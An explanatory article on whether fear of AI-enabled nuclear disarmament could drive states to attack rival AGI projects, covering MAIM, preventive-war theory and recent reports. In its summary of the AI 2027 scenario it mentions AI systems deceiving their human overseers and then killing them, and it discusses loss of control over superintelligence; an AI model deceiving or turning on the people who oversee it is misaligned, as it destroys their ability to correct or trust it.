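# Fear of AI-enabled nuclear disarmament as a motive for attacking rival AGI projects

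## Preventive attack, nuclear retaliation and AI projects

A preventive attack on an AI project is an attempt by one state to stop another from building advanced AI, whether by bombing its data centres, sabotaging its equipment or hacking its systems. Strategists have begun to ask whether nuclear-armed rivals, above all the United States and China, would attack each other's projects. One possible motive is fear that one's own nuclear weapons will no longer deter attack. Nuclear powers deter attack largely by threatening to strike back, and a government that expected a rival's AI to make that threat ineffective might decide to wreck the project while it still could.

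*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a stable order, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), based on mutual threats to attack rival AI projects. Other writers doubt that any AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power.

### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage that the attacker would find unacceptable. A disarming strike is an attack meant to remove that ability. The capability depends less on how many warheads a state owns than on how many would survive, receive a launch order and get past the enemy's defences. In an invented example, a state has 300 warheads and a tenth of them survive a surprise attack, leaving 30. If the launch order reaches four-fifths of those, 24 are launched, and if missile defences stop half, 12 reach their targets. Few war aims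 would justify losing twelve cities. The attacker also could not measure any of these fractions beforehand, so it would have to allow for the possibility that twenty or more warheads got through.

The larger nuclear powers spread their weapons across several kinds of launcher. Ballistic missile submarines hide in the ocean for weeks or months, so an attacker has to find and sink all of them at nearly the same time. Mobile launchers, mostly heavy trucks, carry missiles by road between hiding places. Silos are underground launch tubes of steel and concrete that satellites can photograph, so they rely on strength and number for protection. An attacker has to land a warhead close to each one, and the defender may fire the missiles before those warheads arrive. Bombers are easy targets on a runway, but crews can disperse them or keep some in the air, and a state can store spare bombs for them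 deep underground.

All of these weapons depend on command links: the sensors, cables, radios, computers and people that carry warnings to the leadership and orders back to the crews. Submarines are harder to reach because a submerged crew can receive orders only by radio or sound.

The political scientist James Fearon examines the political effects of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, rather than because of their explosive power. In earlier wars, a country that lost on the battlefield had little left with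 which to hurt the victor, whereas a country with surviving nuclear weapons can lose every battle and still destroy the victor's capital.

Fearon uses North Korea as an example. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, although Fearon notes that its ability to bombard Seoul with conventional weapons is also part of the explanation. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they do not undermine that security and have not enabled it to make the Kim government give up its weapons programme. By the same reasoning, a state that is confident it can retaliate with nuclear weapons need not fear conquest, even if a rival grows far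 richer or fields much better conventional forces.

A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons may still have much to fear, because retaliation protects its survival much better than it protects the other things it wants to keep. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the stakes can outbid a stronger opponent. Nuclear powers can therefore still fight over a place such as Taiwan or Kashmir, and outlying territory may still change hands by force.

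Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI might threaten nuclear forces by creating a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, by pinpointing mobile launchers, or by making missile defence good enough to stop whatever a first strike had missed. Fearon considers an AI that breaks into an adversary's command system to disable it or take it over.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

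A preemptive attack responds to an enemy attack that seems imminent, while a preventive attack responds to a more distant threat. In the preventive case, the enemy may have no plan to attack, but the attacker expects to be in a worse position later and prefers to act now. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not.

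Bombing an unfinished AI project would be preventive, even in the last week before completion, because the danger would come from what the rival might do with the finished system. Many authors, however, use "preemptive" for both preventive and preemptive attacks. The impulse to attack preventively predates AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise.

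Mueller deliberately extends the term "preventive war" beyond actual wars to any use of armed force or related means, including cyberattacks, that goes beyond normal peaceful competition. The wider meaning suits AI because the possible targets are so varied. An attacker might target data centres, chip factories, power lines or the models themselves, and might also threaten, corrupt or kill researchers. The means range from long-range missiles to subtle software corruption that the victim mistakes for its own error. Sabotage is a narrower term for damage short of open war, whether covert or overt, by cyber, human or physical means.

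According to Mueller, the response to an attack depends most on how destructive and outrageous it is and how easily the victim can tell who did it. Missiles hitting a data centre in Tennessee would leave little doubt about either. If a government instead sabotaged a training run so that it failed for no clear reason, the victim might never trace the failure to anyone, and that government would have less reason to fear retaliation.

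An AI facility might also come under attack for reasons unrelated to AI. In a war over Taiwan, either side might hit the other's data centres to weaken its economy or armed forces. The damage could look the same as in an attack motivated by fear of what the AI would soon become.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. Deterrence by denial does this by making the act unlikely to succeed, as a missile shield would. Deterrence by punishment does it by threatening to harm the opponent afterwards. Nuclear retaliation is the clearest example of punishment, because it relies on the threat to the attacker's cities and does nothing to protect the defender's own.

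A state that wants to protect its own AI project can try either. For denial, Mueller suggests air defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and enough spare capacity that no single loss is fatal. These measures require money and slow research before any attack occurs, and an attacker can still target whatever is left unprotected. Mueller adds that denial deters only if the attempt itself uses up or risks something the attacker values. A hacking attempt, unlike an attack with armoured divisions, may risk so little that even a tiny chance of success makes it worth repeating.

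Deterrence by punishment does not require defending every substation, but the threat has to be believable. The victim must be able to identify the attacker and be willing to retaliate, knowing that the attacker can hit back. Mueller doubts that threatening to damage the attacker's own AI sector in return would be enough, and expects that the victim would have to threaten greater harm. A threat of this size may be hard to believe as a response to quiet sabotage that causes no casualties.

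Denial and punishment also apply in the other direction. A state that warns its rival "we will disable your project if you try for dominance" is threatening denial, because disabling the project would make the attempt fail. If doing so would also destroy much else, the threat includes punishment.

### AGI, superintelligence and the position in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of important tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for either. Mueller's definition of AGI includes the ability to improve itself without human help, and many forecasts of sudden military and economic change are based on that ability. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from present-day models to superintelligence, and calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities"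 more a placeholder than a definition.

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the technology as a whole, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An official statement that contains the term may therefore refer to ordinary AI systems.

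The United States leads China narrowly in AI models and widely in computing power. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a commentary published by Freedom Frequency in November 2026, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead and US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, but gives no source for either figure. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also reports a possible gap of up to nine months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio of computing power at about nine to one. The evidence is firmer for a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted cooling units on satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres and estimated that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (plausible range 36,000 to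 141,000), about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American export controls on chips explain much of the difference in computing power, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think it unlikely that China's leading chip designer will catch up by 2030. China is stronger in electricity. By Wang's count, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States.

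A lead of a few months in models is also easy to lose. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of it overnight by stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying research secrets, or distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It is also uncertain whether both governments are racing to build AGI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"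 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

### The reasoning behind an attack

For fear of disarmament to lead a government to attack, its leaders have to accept five propositions, each a link in one chain.

1. The rival's project will succeed. It will produce the feared level of AI, and will not stall or end in something useful but unremarkable.
2. Success will yield a means of disarming us. Greater wealth or better tanks would not be enough, since a state with secure retaliation can live with both. The AI's ideas would also have to become working sensors, weapons and trained crews, and Fearon stresses how many factories and organisational decisions lie in between.
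3. The rival would use or exploit it. It need not launch anything. A state that could disarm another might simply start giving it orders.
4. We can see this in time. Intelligence services have to recognise the danger while an attack would still help, and Mueller expects outsiders to find progress towards AGI hard to monitor with any precision.
5. Attacking now is better than every alternative. The alternatives include building more submarines, catching up, stealing the technology and striking a bargain, and the comparison has to count the rival's revenge.

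Each link can fail separately. For instance, a government might be sure that the American project will succeed but doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Mueller raises this possibility about Chinese leaders. Mueller also raises the possibility that they might be content to let the Americans succeed first, then copy the result and put it to better use, in which case sabotage would damage what they hoped to copy.

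A chain of this kind is less likely to hold than it seems to somebody who finds every step plausible. If each of the five steps independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would be true about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the steps are not independent, since a spectacular success by the rival would make several of them look more likely at once. Even a one-in-three chance would alarm a government that believes its survival is at stake.

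Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how close it actually is or what it would actually do. An AI that could never find a submarine might still provoke an attack if the other side's admirals were convinced that it could. Conversely, a government that wrongly trusted its submarines to stay hidden would see no reason to attack, and would learn of its mistake too late to act.

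## Proposals and forecasts of attacks on rival AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, contains the fullest argument that states will attack each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They want the United States to deter bids for AI dominance, keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and rogue states, and use AI to strengthen its own economy and armed forces. MAIM is their proposal for deterrence.

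In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly to oppose this plan, which had gained support in Washington. They object that such a plan works only if China lets it proceed.

### Why a rival would not sit by

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build a superintelligence puts its rivals' survival at risk whether it keeps or loses control of the system, so a rival has reason to stop the project whichever outcome it thinks more likely. If the state keeps control, it may gain a monopoly on power and be able to dictate terms to everyone else. If it loses control, the AI endangers every country, including those that had no part in building it.

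Fear of nuclear disarmament arises in the case where the builder keeps control of its AI, and rivals would then also have economic and conventional military dominance to fear. A government that feared a runaway AI would have reason to attack even if it were certain that its submarines were safe. On this account, secure nuclear forces would remove one motive for an attack but leave others.

In a summary of the argument posted as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", whereas in the paper they "may threaten to sabotage" them. These are different forecasts, because a state whose threat succeeds doesn't have to carry it out, and continued sabotage between states would mean that their threats were failing.

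### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes what strategists call an "escalation ladder", a series of hostile steps in order of severity. The first step is espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers try to make the project fail or disappoint without revealing who did it. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. A state that finds secrecy too limiting can turn to open cyberattacks on the facilities or the services they need, and then to physical strikes on data centres. The last step is wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI or moves up the existing ladders for conventional and nuclear war.

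Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack at any of these levels a "maiming attack". They expect some leaders to consider bombing if lesser measures fail, because those leaders would think it worse to let one country risk dominating or destroying the world. They also think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and advise states to improve their cyberattack capabilities so they can avoid bombing.

Quiet sabotage carries less risk of retaliation, as Mueller argued, but it is a poor way to send a message, because a laboratory whose training runs keep failing for no visible reason may blame a software problem.

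The authors argue that a state could not feasibly protect its project from attack. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars, including money that would otherwise have been spent on chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be hard, and upgrading its chips might be impossible. A bunker would also not protect against hackers or disloyal staff, and rivals would have years to interfere with its construction. If all of this failed, a rival could still threaten other things that the state values.

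The case against hardening therefore depends less on any one weapon than on the number of possible ways to attack. However, the cost estimates are for a single enormous site, and a project spread over many ordinary data centres would be a different kind of target.

### MAIM as the existing condition

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They argue that a state that bids for dominance should expect to lose its project before completion, because rivals have a motive to disable a threatening project, sabotage is relatively easy, and protection is impractical. This holds without a treaty, and they hope that once governments recognise it, the result will be a stalemate that delays superintelligence and makes reckless races pointless.

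The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation, while MAIM relies on stopping the forbidden act before it is complete, which requires rivals to see when a project has become dangerous. In the terms used earlier, MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial.

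The argument's boldest claim is that this situation already exists. Data centres are clearly vulnerable, and the great powers have the hackers and missiles to attack them, but that doesn't show that a government would do so against a nuclear-armed rival. Stuxnet is an imperfect precedent because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### How the authors would maintain it

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, but they think states must work to maintain it. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. Each side accepted that its cities would remain exposed, because a shield on either side might have tempted its owner to strike first or frightened the other into doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree, similarly, not to fortify their largest data centres, because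 even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that somebody was preparing a bid for dominance and that the time to stop it was running out.

They also want each side to know what the other will tolerate. They recommend that governments make the steps of the ladder clear in advance and make each side's willingness to carry out a maiming attack common knowledge, so that no one mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. Such a threshold might cover, for example, what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better AI systems with hardly any human involvement. A fast recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one and leave rivals very little time to react.

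During the Cold War, the superpowers placed many missile silos far from large cities, and the paper recommends remote sites for large AI data centres for the same reason. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people than one on the edge of a city, and it would also be easier to order. The proposal would in effect make an attack less deadly and the threat of one more believable, which a reader who doubts that the threat would keep the peace may regard as a drawback.

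Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots and office software. The paper predicts that the threat of attack will give governments the leverage to demand inspections, and it cites the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. More speculatively, it suggests that AI systems could inspect a site's code and activity and report only whether the site complied with the agreed limits, whereas a human inspector would learn the host's secrets. It also calls for strict controls on chip smuggling, because a threat that restrains the United States or China may have no effect on an extremist group.

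*Superintelligence Strategy* makes both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates its argument as three claims that lead to two conclusions, one about what states will do and one about what they should do. Someone could accept the prediction and reject the advice. For example, an American official convinced that China would sabotage a US project might decide to disperse and guard the data centres, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

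### Airstrikes to enforce a ban

The idea of bombing data centres had reached a wide audience two years earlier, for a different reason. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote an essay for *Time* in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces and a limit on computing power that would fall as methods improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air.

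This was a recommendation, and it was not about nuclear disarmament. Yudkowsky expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone, American or Chinese, built a superhuman AI with anything like existing methods, whatever the builder intended. The strikes would enforce a rule that applied to all countries, whereas under MAIM each power decides for itself when a rival's project is intolerable.

Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear-armed states should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. His reasoning is consistent given the premise that the alternative is human extinction. Nuclear retaliation deters an attack because it is worse than anything the attacker hopes to avoid, but a leader who accepted that premise would consider extinction worse. Few governments have shown any sign of accepting it.

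### A scenario and a warning about racing

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo and his co-authors present it as their attempt at a forecast and say they do not endorse many of the characters' choices.

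Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model early in 2027, and the US president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in response. The attacks do little serious damage because China has already gathered much of its computing power in one guarded zone and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Later that year, with AI doing most of the research at OpenBrain, American officials begin to consider what would happen if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, and the Pentagon draws up plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centres. Some Chinese officials favour action against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips that the American project uses.

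Nobody carries out the strikes. In both of the story's endings, the governments reach a settlement with the help of their AI systems, though in one the AIs use the settlement to deceive the humans and then kill them. Fear for the nuclear deterrent is one reason for planning the strikes, along with a more general fear of falling behind. A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent, and this one is useful for its detail about how failed cyberattacks might lead officials to consider using missiles. It cannot show that the series is likely, because each added detail makes the whole story less probable even as it makes it easier to imagine.

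Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, warned in a September 2025 paper for the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that unrestrained competition between countries could lead to disaster in several ways. For example, governments might feel they must strike first. Brundage wants states to avoid this outcome, and he attributes the pressure to strike more to the race itself than to any specific threat to missiles or submarines.

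### Nuclear deterrence as the central question

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, published *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) three weeks after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. They argued that the most important question about the AGI race was whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. In their view, the winner will not rule the world if deterrence holds, and if it breaks, the world is in grave danger no matter who wins.

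They argue that if only one country had AGI, it could set the equivalent of millions of brilliant scientists to work on new missiles, drones and cyberattacks, and might be able to defeat every other country in a conventional war. It might then be tempted to make its advantage permanent by attacking its rivals before they built their own AGI. Most discussions of MAIM instead concern a state that is behind.

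Goldstein and Salib then consider Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that such a country could also disarm its nuclear-armed rivals. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If he is right, the first country with AGI could soon be the only nuclear power, free to demand tribute or annex any territory it wanted.

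They are not convinced that he is. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and the designs of bombs and missiles still rely on fairly simple technology, which gives a clever opponent less to exploit. American nuclear weapons are not connected to a network through which an AI could hack them directly. The physics of seawater limits how far useful information such as engine noise can travel, and better sensors would not change that. They think the systems that carry launch orders are more vulnerable. They warn against underrating what AI could do, but they call imagining an AI that can do anything the second most common mistake.

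A threatened country would also have time to respond, and the responses Goldstein and Salib discuss involve its own nuclear arsenal. As far as the public knows, only the US president can order a nuclear launch, so the United States might give more people that authority in case an AI-directed drone killed the president. Other countries might install "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless somebody keeps sending a signal to stop them. A weak state could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities and forests makes the climate collapse. Missile defences would be useless against that threat because the bombs would not be launched. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because each would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

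The article is therefore a warning, explicitly based on the loss of the nuclear deterrent. It does not include attacks on the rival's AI project among the responses it lists. This omission matters when predicting how a government would respond to the danger. A state that feared for its deterrent could bomb a foreign data centre, or it could loosen the controls on its own weapons, which might be easier because it requires neither intelligence about the rival nor crossing a border.

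Much like Fearon, Goldstein and Salib think that if deterrence survives, a country that lost the AGI race could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power abroad. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

### The CNAS report

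An August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a well-connected Washington think tank, raised the idea of striking Chinese data centres. Stokes is deputy director of the centre's Indo-Pacific programme and worked on national security in the Obama administration. The published summary, the report's later passages on attack, Stokes's remarks at an online event and the headlines that followed differ a good deal in how far they go towards proposing such strikes.

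In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China if it were imminent or already existed. He makes no judgement about whether or when it will arrive. He considers four phases, in which both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it alone, or both have it, and warns that the boundaries may blur if nobody can tell exactly when AGI has emerged. He doubts that developing AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to find valuable tasks that it could do at a reasonable cost.

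Only one of the summary's nine recommendations bears on attack. It is that the US government run a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how it might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Other recommendations are to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, to track the inputs to AGI, and to create diplomatic channels with China. The summary recommends only studying intervention, so a government could run the exercise and conclude that it should never strike. The summary also gives no nuclear reason for the recommendation. Stokes lists new military capabilities as one of five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, along with economic growth, influence over information, loss of control and political upheaval.

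Wilkins (2026), in the Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages from Stokes's report saying that a "laggard state" might try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He notes that conventional munitions could destroy data centres, but that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that he wanted Washington to consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including preventive strikes before China had AGI. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons while weighing the risk of a general war.

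Discussing the report at the online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to the *South China Morning Post*. He compared the task to that of earlier policymakers who had learned how nuclear weapons worked and then worked out what the science meant for policy. This request for preparation goes further than the summary because it gives particular agencies a task to start now. It also touches on the problem of how a government considering a preventive attack would know that the danger was close enough to justify a war.

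### Headlines and criticism

The claim became stronger as more outlets covered it. The *South China Morning Post* headline had the United States "urged to consider" strikes. In Wilkins's headline, Stokes said it was time to consider them. His article also joins a quotation from the report to the comparison with nuclear weapons, which the Hong Kong paper attributes to the event. Wilkins writes that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, although the report assumes this only as a premise for analysis. A week later, the headline of Collins (2026) on the technology site TechRadar, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, left out "consider" and presented bombing as Stokes's instruction. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, likewise presented the study of an option as a proposal to use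 it, and classified the report itself as a hazard.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit in Washington, told the *South China Morning Post* that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He said that attacking them because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". His objection applies to preventive attacks in general, because the bombing would do immediate harm while its benefit would depend on a guess about a technology that might never work as feared.

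Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, used Hartung's phrase in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which means roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres". The portal China.com republished the article. Guancha is privately run, so the article is not a Chinese government statement, but its closing paragraphs set out Beijing's official position that humans must keep control of military AI and that countries should not turn technology into a weapon or a contest between blocs.

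The article describes the data centres as civilian infrastructure and the case for attacking them as a hypothesis about technology that does not yet exist. It argues that technological competition is no reason to declare war. Guancha acknowledges that a think-tank report is not a decision of the US government, but argues that openly discussing such strikes still damages relations. It also reports Stokes's admission that American intelligence has not for decades been organised to steal technical secrets. The article tells Chinese readers that Americans are discussing preventive strikes on their country's data centres, but does not mention the diplomatic channels that Stokes also recommended.

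## When a threatened state has reason to strike first

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, written thirty years before his work on AGI, Fearon asked why governments that understand their own interests ever go to war. War kills people and destroys wealth, so there should always be a settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. For example, if two states agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over a province, dividing the province about 60 to 40 gives each what it could expect from the war without the destruction.

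Fearon's 1995 article gives two main reasons why such settlements fail. First, governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff. Second, no authority above states can enforce an agreement, so a settlement may be worthless if one side will later want to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon argues that it explains preventive war.

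### The commitment problem

Suppose state A is growing stronger and state B expects to fall behind. B could accept the present division of whatever they dispute, but a stronger A will demand more, and B will have to give way. A would gladly promise not to demand more, because B would have no reason to attack if it believed the promise. But B can see that A will have no reason to keep its promise once it is stronger. If the power B expects to lose is large compared with the damage it would suffer from fighting, B does better to attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

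In Fearon's model, the two states divide something worth 1 in every period. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now, rises to p₂ in the next period and stays there. B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight B gives to the next period compared with this one. A patient government has a δ close to 1, which makes the right-hand side very small, so even a modest shift in power can be enough.

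This can happen without either government misjudging anything. They agree about who would win, and each knows that the other would like to avoid the damage of war. B may fight even if it does not expect to be attacked. Fearon stresses that it fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and gives the 1991 war over Kuwait as an example. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had a great deal of leverage over the American oil supply, even though it would not have invaded the United States.

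German leaders in 1914 similarly feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise that it would never press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself. The fear made German leaders more willing to take risks in a crisis that had other causes.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. A rising state can hand over everything it has now, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less later than it could then win by force. War becomes rational when the shift in a single period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

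In Powell's simplest case, both states are patient, war destroys a fraction w of the prize, and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. B attacks if Δ(1 − w) > w. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, B attacks when the rise is more than 25 percentage points. No rise is enough if war would destroy half or more, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. In this model, a general nuclear war is therefore never worth starting, however fast the rival is growing. The same reasoning can support an attack on an AI project only if the attacker thinks it has a good chance of keeping the fighting well short of general nuclear war.

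Powell also describes a reason for war that does not depend on shifting power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may decide that trying once to remove the threat would be cheaper than paying for deterrence indefinitely. A state that had to keep rebuilding its submarines and command links to stay ahead of a rival's AI might reason this way.

### How an AI project creates the problem

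Suppose the Chinese government expects an American AGI project to produce, within two years, sensors and missile defences good enough to defeat Chinese nuclear retaliation. China can refuse extreme American demands today because a war over them could destroy American cities. In two years, it would be much less able to refuse. Washington would have good reason to promise not to use its new position if the promise prevented an attack, but by the time it held that position, China could no longer punish the United States for breaking the promise.

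*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the power shift problem. It adds a "type shift" problem, in which a country's intentions change. A president may make a sincere promise that a successor breaks, and even officials who stay in office may want more once they can get it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. The fact that private companies build American AI might not reassure China either. The paper cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

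Fearon notes that B's difficulty comes partly from its own inability to commit. If B could bind itself to fight later rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would have no reason to attack now. A secure nuclear arsenal normally comes close to binding a country in this way when its survival is at stake, so an AI that could disarm the country would bring back the commitment problem.

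An AI that could disarm a nuclear power might also change the balance of power suddenly. Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, argues that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross an important military threshold, and that the nuclear threshold is the clearest example. The ability to disarm a nuclear power would be a comparable threshold. Slower changes leave more room for bargaining. Fearon points out that a rising state may even gain by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their neighbours take compensating territory. A state leading in AI might share its technology for the same reason.

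Real governments would know much less than the states in these models, which Patell and Guest think makes reassurance easier. A rival may doubt that AI can bring such an advantage, that the United States is close to having it, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's existence. It may also expect any advantage to be temporary. A promise then only has to reduce the rival's fear enough that war no longer looks worthwhile.

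More information could also increase the fear. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. An inspection that confirmed a government's worst suspicions about a rival's AI project might have the same effect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI and concludes that the risk of war is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem.

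### A worked example

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. A state gains by striking a rival's AI project if

s × d × L > e × N + c

- d is the chance, as the state's leaders see it, that the rival will use the project to subdue their country.
- L is the loss if that happens.
- s is the chance that the strike prevents it.
- e is the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war.
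- N is the loss in that war.
- c stands for other costs, such as sanctions or conventional retaliation.

The left side is the expected harm the strike prevents, and the right side is the expected harm it causes. Let s = 0.5, d = 0.2, L = N = 100, e = 0.05 and c = 1. The left side is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 and the right side is 0.05 × 100 + 1 = 6, so the state strikes. Its expected loss is 20 if it does nothing and 16 if it attacks.

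If the chance of nuclear war is 0.15 instead of 0.05, the right side rises to 16 and the state holds back. It also holds back if L is 40, because the left side falls to 4. A loss of 100 might describe a country left at its rival's mercy, while a loss of 40 might describe one that keeps its independence but loses influence, markets and perhaps an outlying territory.

Much smaller changes also reverse the decision. If the other numbers stay the same, striking is no longer worthwhile once e rises to 0.09, s falls to 0.3 or d falls to 0.12. An intelligence service probably could not reliably tell a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war from a 9 per cent one. The example also assumes that being subdued is as bad as a nuclear war. If leaders thought the war was twice as bad as being subdued, the right side would be 11 and they would not attack.

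The number d is the chance that the first three links in the chain described earlier all hold, meaning that the rival project succeeds, that it produces a means of disarming the country, and that the rival uses it. Multiplying chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.2. Delaney's list of the premises behind such an attack likewise begins with whether China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.

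### What the formula leaves out

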